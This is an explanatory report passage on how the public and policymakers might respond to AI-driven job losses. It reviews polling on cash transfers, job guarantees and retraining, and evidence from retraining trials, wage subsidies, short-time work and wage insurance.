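| A dividend for all from a tax on AI companies and data centers, on a list of seven | Verasight, 1,000 US adults | 40% |
| A UBI for workers displaced by AI, for or against | SciPol, Gallup-Northeastern poll | 48% |
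| A UBI funded by a tax on AI companies, for or against | Data for Progress, US voters | 59% |

The dividend was the most popular of the seven ideas on Verasight's list, followed by free retraining at 37% and easier access to unemployment benefits at 36%. Cash comes first in this poll and a distant second in another, largely because the polls used different formats. People seem to prefer jobs to money when they can have only one, and to accept both when someone else pays.

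Support also depends on who pays. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) describes a poll in which 65% of adults favoured a federal job guarantee paid for by a tax rise on incomes over $200,000. When the tax began at $1 million, support rose to 75%. People are less willing to pay higher taxes themselves, which the majority might have to do if unemployment reached 20%. In the 2018 Gallup-Northeastern poll, fewer than half of those who supported a UBI for displaced workers said they would pay higher personal taxes to fund it.

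Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about cash payments than about jobs. In the 2018 poll, 65% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans supported a UBI for displaced workers. In the Blue Rose survey, creating jobs was the first choice of 57% of Harris voters and 51% of Trump voters. A politician seeking a majority would probably start with jobs, even if AI had made them harder to create.

### Popular with everyone, according to the sponsor

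Retraining has the most consistent support. In June 2026, Working Families Power, a campaign group linked to the left-wing Working Families Party, published a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. The New Republic reported that 73% were concerned that AI would lead to job losses, and at least 80% wanted government support for retraining and education. Large majorities also wanted companies to give notice before replacing workers with AI and to pay taxes towards these programmes.

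The poll's questions reflect its sponsor's interests. For example, 73% agreed with a statement that began "AI should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer", which is hard to disagree with. But the poll defined working class more strictly than usual, counting income, type of work, home ownership and savings as well as the lack of a college degree.

Polls for business-friendly sponsors find similar results. In a Harris poll for the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, 80% of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programmes for workers now (Fortune, 2026).

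The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which wants AI's gains shared more widely, describes a Blue Rose survey of 79 policies in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). To make the questions harder, the survey gave respondents a short argument for and against each policy and required them to take a side. Supporters still outnumbered opponents on 61 policies, and the 12 most popular each had at least 70% support. Policies on training and work were more popular than those on taxes, income support or public ownership. CSAIP warns that popular policies are not necessarily effective. A one-sentence opposing argument is also much weaker than a campaign against a real bill.

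### What changes people's minds

Polls that ask different questions usually also differ in sample and date, so it is hard to say which difference changed the answers. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose which respondents see a piece of information and then compare the groups. Most experiments on automation find little sign that people who learn their jobs are at risk demand more protection, though nearly all start from the idea that they will.

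Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) gave people information about automation, either about jobs in general or about their own. The information changed what they believed about the risk but not which policies they wanted. In Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), however, information about the probability of losing a job did change how much redistribution American workers wanted. Workers who feared automation more were also keener on unions, higher taxes and government handouts, though that correlation alone would prove little, since anxious people may differ from confident ones in many ways.

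Reading a statistic about automation is a weaker experience than watching a machine do your work, so in *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had people use AI. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

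People in the ChatGPT group were no more likely to think they would lose their jobs. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a serious threat or to want the government to limit it. But they were clearly more in favour of the government providing training for everyone who wants it, and they placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that these people expected to do well and wanted help for others who would not.

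This result is weaker than it seems. Support for guaranteed jobs and for unemployment benefits rose only marginally. Men's support for benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and women's fell by the same amount, so the small overall rise came from having too many men in the sample. The increase in support for training also came entirely from men. The shift to the left may only reflect people trying to be consistent with their earlier answers, because they placed themselves politically after answering the questions about social policy.

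University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' caution that the experiment took place at an early stage of AI and that fear for one's own job may grow. There are signs that it has. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* uses four Gallup surveys of US workers between 2023 and early 2026, and finds that those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. This may be because heavy users work in the jobs most exposed to AI. But people's reactions to half an hour with the 2023 version of ChatGPT are also poor evidence of how they feel after months of working with a much better system.

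*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, tested whether explaining the benefits of automation would reduce demands for protection. The study involved about 7,600 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, who all read about a manufacturer introducing new computer technology. One group read only about the drawbacks, as in most news stories. Another read a general statement that automation has drawbacks and benefits. A third saw figures for the product's price and for the jobs and pay of two kinds of worker, before and after the change. In one British version, assembly workers' pay fell from £20,000 to £13,000 while AI specialists' pay rose from £60,000 to £90,000.

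People who learned about the benefits thought the firm's decision was fairer, and the general statement raised their rating about three times as much as the figures. But it did not change their support for any of the eight policies Magistro and colleagues asked about, from basic income to taxing firms that replace workers. People can apparently accept that a firm was right to automate and still want the government to look after the workers. Retraining was again the favourite, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale among people who read only about the costs. The preference for jobs over money disappeared when respondents rated each policy separately, with basic income (3.54) scoring about as high as paying to keep displaced workers and guarantee them jobs (3.50).

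### Paying the losers or slowing the machines

Retraining and cash help people cope with losing a job, but some people want to prevent the loss, and experiments suggest that fear pushes them toward this view. In an experiment published in 2022, Aina Gallego, Alexander Kuo and two colleagues gave people in Spain information about the risks of new technology. According to Haslberger and colleagues, support for slowing technological change rose, but support for compensation did not.

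A larger survey in the United States and Canada suggests that the policies people want are linked to what they expect AI to do. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes the study, in which Sophie Borwein, Magistro and colleagues sorted about 6,000 adults into four groups by what they thought AI would do to prices, products and workers. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or stop job losses. Optimists, who thought AI would mostly help workers do their jobs, preferred retraining and other help with adapting. These beliefs already lined up with party politics, though Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, begin by observing that AI is not yet a strongly polarising issue.

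This may explain some of the contradiction between the polls and the academic literature. Haslberger and colleagues' review of earlier studies found that workers at risk from technology tend to want benefits and redistribution, and only a handful of studies found that they want more training. The wider public puts training near the top of its list, so people seem to favor retraining more when it is for others.

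People who doubt that compensation will arrive have good reason to prefer restrictions on the machines. A worker who keeps a job is paid now, whereas a later parliament can cut promised compensation. Blue Rose found that 56% of Americans distrusted leaders who say AI will create productivity that benefits everyone, while 36% trusted them. But restriction, like other job protection, does little for people who can't get hired.

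Only 18% of respondents chose a ban in Verasight's June poll. CBS News (2026) found in a March survey of 2,500 adults that more people wanted government to restrict AI than to promote it, especially among those who expected job losses. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from September, reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. In an April survey of 2,000 British people by King's College London, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies. The polls mostly measure a general wish to slow AI, which is not the same as support for a particular rule that makes a product more expensive or a hospital less efficient.

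### Losing faith in democracy

Expecting mass job losses might weaken people's trust in democracy before many jobs are lost. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, ran experiments on 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI replaces workers, others that it creates jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part politically in decisions about AI's future.

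An earlier version of the paper also includes a survey of 37,097 people in 38 European countries. Most saw AI as replacing labour, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy, even after the researchers controlled for many political and social differences.

The experiments compare bad news with good news, so part of the gap may come from the good news reassuring people. They also measure attitudes right after reading, and the effect of a few paragraphs may wear off within days. Armin Granulo suggests in a press release from LMU Munich that politicians could change these beliefs by explaining that democratic choices can shape AI's effect on work. That might backfire if the jobs then disappeared anyway.

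The drop in willingness to take part in politics is the finding most relevant to whether democracies could live with lasting high unemployment. If people who expect to be replaced conclude that politics is useless, governments will face less pressure to help them. The unemployed in Marienthal withdrew from politics in much the same way, though they had already lost their jobs.

### Do people get used to having no job?

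People could also tolerate lasting joblessness if it stopped making them unhappy. The best evidence on this comes from panel surveys, which interview the same people every year, so researchers can compare each person's satisfaction with life before, during and after unemployment. This rules out the possibility that unemployed people are less satisfied only because gloomy people are more likely to lose their jobs.

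Most of the harm from unemployment comes from losing things other than income. A 1998 study by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men through the 1980s and found that becoming unemployed greatly lowered their life satisfaction, and that lost income explained only a small part of the fall. Marie Jahoda, who led the Marienthal study, argued in later work that a job also gives people a structure to the day, regular contact with others and a recognised place in society. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies in 2009 and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. The gap was wider in countries with weak unemployment protection, so money does help.

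Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested the value of work in refugee camps in Bangladesh. They randomly chose some refugees to be offered paid work and others to receive the same money without working. Work improved well-being much more than money alone, and two-thirds of the workers said they would keep working for a while without pay. These refugees are an extreme case because they cannot legally hold ordinary jobs, but their answers match the preference for guaranteed jobs in the polls.

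People mostly do not get used to unemployment. Richard Lucas, Andrew Clark and colleagues studied more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and reported in 2004 that people who became unemployed recovered some of their lost life satisfaction but on average did not return to their earlier level, even after finding work. A second spell of unemployment lowered satisfaction as much as the first. In a 2008 study of 20 years of German data, Clark and others found that people adapted fully to divorce and to the death of a spouse, but found little evidence that men adapted to unemployment.

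Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to describe the previous day in detail. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed similar activities less, but their average mood over the day was about as good as that of the employed because they did not have to spend hours at work. When people rate their satisfaction with life, they may partly be judging whether they are living as they should.

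If so, unemployment might hurt less where it is common. In 2003, Clark found that unemployed people in Britain, particularly men, were less unhappy if they lived in a region with high unemployment or with someone else who was out of work. Those whose well-being fell least when they lost a job also tended to stay unemployed longer. Joblessness could then perpetuate itself, because people would feel less pressure to escape it, and perhaps to vote against it, as it became more common.

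In 2014, Adrian Chadi found the opposite in Germany, where unemployment hurt people more in regions with higher unemployment, possibly because they had less hope of finding work. But people who felt ashamed of living on public money suffered less where the pressure to earn one's own living was weaker. The evidence that societies get used to joblessness is therefore mixed, and it comes from places where most working-age adults still had jobs.

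Whether people without work are called unemployed or retired affects how satisfied they are with life. Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied when they retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed, while people who retired from a job did not. Pensioners aren't expected to work, so a government might relieve a good deal of unhappiness if it could make not working respectable. The polls suggest most Americans would resist the idea.

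Simon Luechinger, Stephan Meier and Alois Stutzer found in 2010 that when unemployment rises, life satisfaction falls more among private-sector employees than among public employees, whose jobs are safer. Even if mass unemployment became ordinary enough to trouble the unemployed less, it could still frighten people with jobs, who would be most of the voters.

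## Trials of retraining

Voters and parties of almost every kind like retraining, and economists have been running trials of it for decades. Retraining is meant to teach displaced workers skills that are in demand, so that they find work sooner or get better-paid work. It succeeds only if the worker can learn the skill in the time available, a job that needs it exists, and employers trust the certificate.

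Simple before-and-after comparisons overstate the benefits of training, because people tend to sign up just after their earnings have dropped, and many would have recovered without a course. The best studies therefore compare trainees with similar people who missed out by chance.

### Job-search help and funded courses

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a 1982 US law, paid for training for poor adults and for young people who had left school. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) describes a randomized trial of 21,000 people in 16 areas. A lottery gave some applicants access to the programme and barred the rest for 18 months, though those barred could look for training elsewhere. Participants typically took courses of three to four months, according to Education Week (1992).

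Over 30 months, access to the program raised women's earnings by about 10% and men's by about 5%, which was enough to cover the cost. It did not raise young people's earnings. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, then used Social Security records to follow the groups for five years, and by the fifth year the adults' advantage was no longer statistically significant. Education Week (1994) reported that the Clinton administration was already proposing to cut year-round services for out-of-school youths by 10% when the young people's results came out. Young workers are the group whose jobs AI seems to have reduced so far, but the young people in the trial were poor and few had been to college, so their results are weak evidence about how retraining would work for jobless graduates.

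A later trial separated staff support from funded training, which JTPA had combined. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* covers more than 35,000 people who went to public job centres in 28 randomly chosen areas between late 2011 and early 2013, under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), which replaced JTPA. One group could use only basic services such as job listings. A second also got one-to-one help from staff with career planning and looking for work. A third got all of this and could apply for a funded course.

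The staff help raised earnings by $3,300 (7%) over three years according to government records, or by $7,100 (20%) over 30 months according to a survey. These gains are surprisingly large, given that people offered the help received on average only 27 more minutes of one-to-one attention than those who were not. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since the records cover everyone in the trial and do not depend on memory. Even by that figure, society gained about $3,000 per person after costs.

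Adding access to funded courses produced no further gain within 30 months. Trainees lost earnings while they studied and did not make them up later. But the test was weak, because many people without access paid for courses themselves or found other funding. Half of those with access took a course, compared with 41% of those without, a difference of 9 points. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter, average pay in the group with access would rise by only about $90, which is easy to miss.

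About one in five trainees in the trial left before finishing. Only 41% of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it. Unemployment averaged about 8% in 2012, and funding for the programmes was at its lowest in more than a decade, so better-funded courses in a stronger economy might have done better.

### Longer training for workers hurt by imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers displaced by imports, pays for much longer training. A Labor Department investigator decides whether imports or offshoring caused a group's layoffs. Cases are assigned almost at random, and some investigators approve more than others, so similar groups can get different decisions. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used these differences between investigators to estimate the programme's effects on about 300,000 workers.

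Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. But by the tenth year, their annual earnings were no higher than the others'. The gains faded only in states where the training was short, so Hyman thinks the workers' new skills went out of date.

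Over two years, the programme spends about $10,000 a year per worker on training and $15,000 a year on extended unemployment benefits. The total of about $50,000 is roughly what the worker gains. Hyman estimates the annual rate of return at 0 to 9.1% and considers this a lower bound, partly because not every approved worker used the programme. The estimate is most reliable for borderline cases, where the choice of investigator could change the decision.

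An earlier evaluation by Peter Schochet and colleagues found mostly disappointing results. They followed workers laid off in 2005 and 2006. Many of those who retrained finished their courses during the financial crisis, while people who skipped training could find work before it. Whether two years of retraining helps a worker depends partly on the labour market afterwards, which is hard to predict.

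Hyman found that, in areas with high unemployment, the programme made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market. Moving would help much less if AI were eliminating jobs everywhere. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends policies that target particular places, even if AI spreads job losses more widely than trade did.

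A similar programme for AI would need someone to decide whether AI had caused a layoff, which is harder to establish than a rise in imports. It would also miss the people AI has affected most so far, because graduates who were never hired have no layoff to investigate.

### Programmes built around employers

Sector programmes get the best results. They choose an industry that is short of staff, ask its employers what they need, and train people for those jobs. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomized trials of eight such programmes with a total of 6,465 participants. Most participants were Black or Hispanic, and few had college degrees. The table gives results from three of the trials. The gains are averages for everyone offered a place, including people who never took it up.

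| Programme | Training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest measured gain | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | Up to 32 weeks, in fields such as IT, health care and manufacturing | 14% | 12% (year 6) | $4,459 to $7,527 |
| Year Up, ages 18 to 24 | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, mostly in IT and business | 39% | 34% (year 5) | $23,135 |
| Project Quest, San Antonio | One to three years at a community college, in health care | Small loss | 15% (year 11) | About $10,500, plus the colleges' own costs |

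Katz and colleagues tested several explanations for these gains. One is that employers provide too little training in skills that other firms also want, because rivals can poach the trained workers. If sector programmes fill that gap, their graduates' gains should last. Another is that the programmes just respond quickly to temporary shortages of workers, in which case the gains should fade as more people train. The gains lasted between five and eleven years, which favours the first explanation.

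The extra support, such as coaching and help with finding a job, might also explain all of the gains. Two WorkAdvance providers began by placing about half their participants in jobs before training them. They largely gave this up after disappointing results, and earnings gains were larger among people who joined later. This suggests that the training matters, but the difference was not statistically clear and the two approaches were not assigned at random.

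The effect of training also depends on the industry. Per Scholas, a New York provider that trains people for IT jobs, raised trainees' second-year earnings by 26%. St. Nick's Alliance, also in New York, moved people into pest control and environmental clean-up but hardly raised their earnings, because those jobs paid about the same as the ones they would otherwise have had.

Sector programmes mostly help people get better jobs and do much less to raise employment. WorkAdvance raised employment by about 5 percentage points after two years, but that effect had disappeared by years five and six, while the earnings gain remained. Year Up's effect on employment disappeared in the third year. These programmes are therefore good evidence that training can reduce low pay, but much weaker evidence that it can reduce joblessness.

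Programmes like WorkAdvance are also hard to expand. Its providers interviewed applicants and tested their reading and maths, and some required a drug test or a high-school diploma. The researchers randomly assigned only people who had passed this screening, so the 12% gain applies to motivated people with basic skills. Katz and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model would work with looser screening.

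The number of job vacancies also limits how far retraining can expand. The four trials together enrolled fewer than 7,100 people, while 7.1 million Americans were unemployed in October 2026. A programme a hundred times larger would soon fill the best vacancies in its chosen industry, or push down the pay. Even at small scale, three later programmes that trained people for health care jobs did not detectably raise earnings within three years. Their participants received little more training than the comparison groups, and the jobs they trained for paid less than Project Quest's. But a manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28%.

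Per Scholas and Year Up had the largest gains by preparing people for entry-level jobs in IT, business and finance, which are among the jobs most exposed to AI. Health care looks safer, but training for its better-paid jobs takes longer. Project Quest's gains probably did not cover its costs until the ninth year, whereas Per Scholas raised earnings by more than six times its cost within five years. If AI might take over an occupation within a decade, long courses for it are a risky investment.

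### Retraining workers exposed to AI

Two recent studies of the current American system, which Congress set up in 2014 under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), reach rather different conclusions. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched about 108,000 trainees with similar people from similar occupations who had received only help with finding a job. Among people from occupations highly exposed to AI, trainees earned about $1,470 (14%) more a quarter than the comparison group. Those who trained for AI-intensive work gained only about $1,040 a quarter. A later version, with data up to 2024, reports that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because they moved to less exposed occupations.

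These are large gains, but caseworkers chose the trainees instead of assigning training by lottery, and they may have picked people who would have done well anyway. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the trainees were mostly displaced workers on lower incomes and that the result does not mean everyone should take a course. Results for former cashiers and office clerks are a poor guide to how a laid-off accountant would fare. AI could also do much less during most of the years studied than it can now.

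In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) used 23 million records from the same system to study whether participants moved into work that was harder to automate, and found that most did not. Only about 5% of participants received any training, and the rest got lighter help such as job matching. Of the participants with adequate records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

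Among those who trained, 76% earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29% to jobs with less routine manual work. Many had been earning very little when they enrolled, so part of the rise in pay is probably recovery from a temporary low. The most common job after training was driving heavy trucks, at 16%, which self-driving vehicles may eventually threaten. The records leave out people who were still unemployed afterwards, so the real results were probably worse.

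Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine a job was, not how exposed it was to AI. Someone who moves from a warehouse to an office may do less routine work but be more exposed to AI. Both studies are consistent with the view that training raises the pay of those who find work but doesn't move most participants into jobs at less risk of automation. Apprenticeships, in which an employer has already taken the person on, had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data but made up only about 2% of the system's training.

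The system is also small, providing training vouchers to about 200,000 people a year at a cost of $500 million, or about $2,500 each. More funding could fix that, but Jacobs and Canedy worry more that there may not be enough secure, well-paid jobs to retrain for.

### When there are too few jobs

Most studies of retraining compare people who were trained with people who were not, so they cannot show whether the trained people took jobs that the others would have had. Suppose 100 people are competing for 20 jobs, so that each has a 20% chance. If 20 of them are trained, and employers are then twice as likely to choose each of them as an untrained applicant, the trained have a 33% chance and the others about 17%. In a trial, training would appear to double people's chances of finding work, even though there are still only 20 jobs. If all 100 took the course, everyone's chance would be back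 to 20%.

Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested whether job-search help gets some people jobs at the expense of others, in an experiment in France published in 2013. They offered intensive help to young, educated job seekers and randomly varied the share who got the offer in each area. They could then compare people who got no offer in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did. The help got people into stable jobs sooner, but the gains were temporary. Where unemployment was high, they came partly at the expense of job seekers who had not been helped. Katz and colleagues note that this displacement did not appear where unemployment was low. The WIA trial took place when unemployment was about 8%, so part of the gain from staff help may have come at the expense of other job seekers.

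The number of jobs is not fixed in normal times. If good applicants are easier to find, firms fill vacancies faster and may open more of them. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) points to shortages of nurses and skilled tradespeople, and training someone for a job that would otherwise stay empty adds to employment. But it also warns against treating "let's train everyone for the jobs of the future" as a silver bullet. Retraining lowers unemployment only by raising *f*, the one of the two rates that measures the share of all jobless people who find work each month, and moving one applicant ahead of another does not change *f*.

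Economists disagree about whether training works better in good times or bad. In a 2018 review of more than 200 evaluations of programmes for the unemployed, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber found that average effects were close to zero in the short run and larger after two or three years, especially for programmes that teach skills. Programmes were more likely to show gains in a recession. But Hyman and colleagues found that recent American training produced gains mostly in years when employers were short of staff.

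Displacement may explain part of the disagreement. When jobs are scarce, trained applicants can push members of the comparison group out of work, which widens the measured gap between the two groups without creating any jobs. So gains measured in a recession are a poor reason to expect retraining to solve lasting unemployment. The recessions in the review also mostly ended, and trainees could use their new skills in the recovery. Anthropic accepts that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving may not restore full employment.

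Changing who gets the jobs can still be worthwhile. If employers avoid the long-term unemployed, training can help some of them compete for jobs again and stop the same people from being jobless year after year. It would also spread the risk of unemployment more evenly, which in Alt and Iversen's model raises the majority's support for benefits.

Governments also like retraining for a less creditable reason, because it can lower the unemployment rate even if nobody is hired. People on full-time courses who are not looking for work do not count as unemployed, and neither do people who have given up looking.

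## Wage subsidies, wage insurance and guaranteed jobs

Retraining prepares people for vacancies but does little to create them. Governments can also spend money on jobs directly. A *wage subsidy* raises a worker's pay or lowers an employer's wage bill so that firms employ more people. Under *short-time work*, a firm cuts hours instead of staff and the state replaces part of the lost pay. *Wage insurance* temporarily covers part of the pay cut when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job. Under a *job guarantee*, the government promises paid work to anyone who wants it. The table shows how each could affect one worker over a year.

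| Policy | Example | Employer pays | Government pays | Worker receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for low earners | A parent of two earns $15,000 and gets a 40% credit | $15,000 | $6,000 | $21,000 |
| Hiring credit | A firm fills a $30,000 job and claims $6,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Short-time work | A firm halves the hours of a $40,000 job, and the state replaces 60% of the lost pay | $20,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 |
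| Wage insurance | Someone who earned $60,000 takes a $40,000 job, and the state pays half the gap | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Job guarantee | The state employs someone full time at $25 an hour | Nothing | $52,000 | $52,000 |

Apart from the job guarantee, all of these policies depend on employers preferring a person to a machine. Suppose a person costs a firm $40,000 a year and an AI system could do the same work for $30,000. The firm has no financial reason to keep the person unless a subsidy covers the $10,000 difference. If the price of the system halves, the subsidy has to be $25,000, and if it halves again, $32,500. As AI gets cheaper, the subsidy approaches the entire wage.

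Paying the subsidy to the worker instead of the firm does not solve this problem, because the wage itself then has to fall to the price of the AI. The US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour comes to $15,080 for a full-time year, so once the AI costs less than that, no American firm can legally pay a full-time worker as little as the AI costs.

This arithmetic assumes that AI does the whole job as well as a person. Where it does only part of a job, a worker using AI may be worth more to an employer than before and need no subsidy. Some customers will also pay extra for a human nurse or teacher. Subsidies are most useful where people are only slightly more expensive than machines. Nobody knows how many jobs will be in that position, or for how long.

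### Subsidies for workers and employers

The Earned Income Tax Credit is the main American subsidy for low earners. A parent of two gets 40 cents for every dollar earned up to about $18,000 a year, after which the credit levels off and then shrinks as earnings rise. Nada Eissa and Jeffrey Liebman found in 1996 that the credit's 1986 expansion raised the share of single mothers in the labour force by up to 2.8 percentage points, compared with single women without children. Henrik Kleven later re-examined the credit's expansions and found clear employment gains only after the one in 1993, when welfare reform was pushing single mothers into work and the economy was booming.

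Tax credits for workers can raise employment only by making more people want jobs, and when unemployment is high, employers already have plenty of applicants. Extra applicants also let employers pay less. Using a model of the labour market, Jesse Rothstein estimated in 2010 that each dollar spent on the US Earned Income Tax Credit raised workers' incomes by only 73 cents, because wages fell, including those of people who did not qualify. Tax credits would therefore do little about mass unemployment. They would better address the other possible harm from AI, full employment at very low pay.

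Hiring credits encourage employers to hire more people, but much of the money pays for workers they would have hired anyway. John Bishop and Mark Montgomery studied an American credit for hiring disadvantaged workers and concluded in 1993 that at least 70% of the money went to hires employers would have made without it. At that rate, a $6,000 credit costs the government $20,000 for each extra job.

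France got better value from a credit it introduced in December 2008 for firms with fewer than ten staff that hired low-paid workers. Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon found that it clearly raised employment and left wages unchanged. They think it worked largely because firms had not expected it, it was temporary, and wages in the jobs it covered could not easily change. Lasting unemployment would call for a permanent credit, which they estimate would cost much more per job where wages can adjust.

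Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden tried something closer to what AI may require by cutting the payroll tax on workers aged 26 or under from 31% to 15%. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that this raised young people's employment rate by 2 to 3 percentage points, and by more where youth unemployment had been high. But the gain came mainly from firms letting fewer young people go, whereas AI seems to stop firms from hiring them.

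Cheap AI could make hiring credits more wasteful. A $6,000 credit changes a firm's decision only when a person costs up to $6,000 more than the machine. If AI can do most jobs either far more cheaply than people or not at all, few decisions fall in that range, and almost all of the money goes to firms that would have hired a person anyway.

Anthropic proposes multi-year tax credits for firms that adopt AI but keep their staff and move them into substantially different work. It accepts that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud, as an American pandemic relief programme did. They would also not help graduates who have been unable to find a job.

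### Short-time work

Short-time work helps firms keep skilled staff in a slump, when they may otherwise have to find and train new ones a few months later. Germany's scheme, called *Kurzarbeit*, replaces 60% of the net pay that workers lose when their hours are cut, or 67% for parents, normally for up to a year. In 2009 German output fell by more than 5% and about 1.5 million workers were on the scheme at its peak, but unemployment hardly rose. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* attributes this partly to *Kurzarbeit*. German workers had also built up overtime before the crisis, so firms could cut hours by letting them take that time off.

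Studies comparing firms within other countries found that short-time work had benefits in the same recession. Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that in France it saved jobs cheaply in firms whose revenue had collapsed but only reduced hours in other firms. In Switzerland, Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler found that it prevented layoffs rather than just postponing them.

Italy had a longer slump and worse results. Its main scheme for firms in trouble covered only those above a certain size in certain industries, so Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais could compare firms on either side of these limits. In a 2023 study, they found that the scheme cut hours per worker by roughly 40% and increased the number of employees by a similar proportion. But it attracted firms that were already unproductive, and these did not recover. The extra jobs disappeared when the payments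 stopped, and workers gained no lasting protection. Other firms in the same areas also grew more slowly, because people they might have hired stayed in their subsidised jobs.

That last problem would matter less if unemployment were 15%, since growing firms would have plenty of applicants. The rest of the Italian experience is discouraging, because AI would be an extreme case of a lasting shock. Once a machine has taken over the work, the firm will not need the hours back, and short-time work becomes just a benefit that the state pays through an employer.

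Governments would find it hard to tell firms that have temporarily lost customers from firms that are replacing staff with automation, because both would be applying for the same money at the same time. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession.

### Wage insurance

Displaced workers often have to choose between waiting for a job like their old one and taking a worse one now. Wage insurance makes the worse job easier to accept. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) traces proposals for it back to at least the late 1980s, but few governments have tried it. According to IZA World of Labor's *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, most countries instead require severance pay, which follows a fixed schedule regardless of how much a worker's pay falls.

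The United States has tried wage insurance within Trade Adjustment Assistance, which required most workers displaced by imports to retrain to receive extended unemployment benefits. Those aged 50 or over could instead take a lower-paid job and receive half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years. The law capped the total at $10,000 or $12,000, depending on the year, so the worker in the table would have reached the cap in little more than a year.

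The age limit made the scheme easy to evaluate, because workers just under and just over 50 are very similar. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, describes their study of 76,500 workers who left about 1,000 firms. Being eligible raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 (26%) more, not counting the payments, mainly because they spent less time out of work. Their new jobs were about as good as those of the slightly younger workers. The scheme paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

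A more generous offer had much less effect in Canada. In the 1990s, a randomized trial called the Earnings Supplement Project offered displaced workers 75% of the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. Howard Bloom and colleagues found that the offer raised full-time employment by only about 4 percentage points and barely reduced spending on unemployment benefits. Only about a fifth of those who got the offer collected a payment. From 2003, Germany paid unemployed people over 50 who took lower-paid jobs half of the difference in net pay. Few people used the scheme, and a 2006 evaluation found no clear effect on employment.

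One likely reason for the difference is that the participants differed. The American workers were older and less educated than most displaced workers and had spent longer with their employer, so they probably had more pay to lose. Many Canadians either found work at similar pay or did not find a job in time to qualify, so the insurance paid them nothing.

The American workers were also compared with people who had to retrain and lost earnings while they studied. Some of the benefit of wage insurance may have come from letting people skip the training, and some of the savings from not paying extended benefits during it. If so, a national scheme for people on ordinary unemployment benefits might have results closer to Canada's.

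A large scheme could also lower wages. If an employer cuts its offer to the worker in the table from $40,000 to $38,000, the insurance payment rises by $1,000, so the worker loses only $1,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive warn that employers who expect many applicants to have insurance may offer lower wages.

The economist Robert Litan has promoted wage insurance for two decades. In 2005, when the worry was that firms would move office work abroad, a brief he co-wrote estimated that a national scheme would cost roughly $3.5 billion a year (Brookings, 2005). *Wage insurance* (Litan, 2016) presented it as an idea that both parties might support. In October 2026 he returned to the idea in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, a costed proposal to protect workers from AI-driven disruption.

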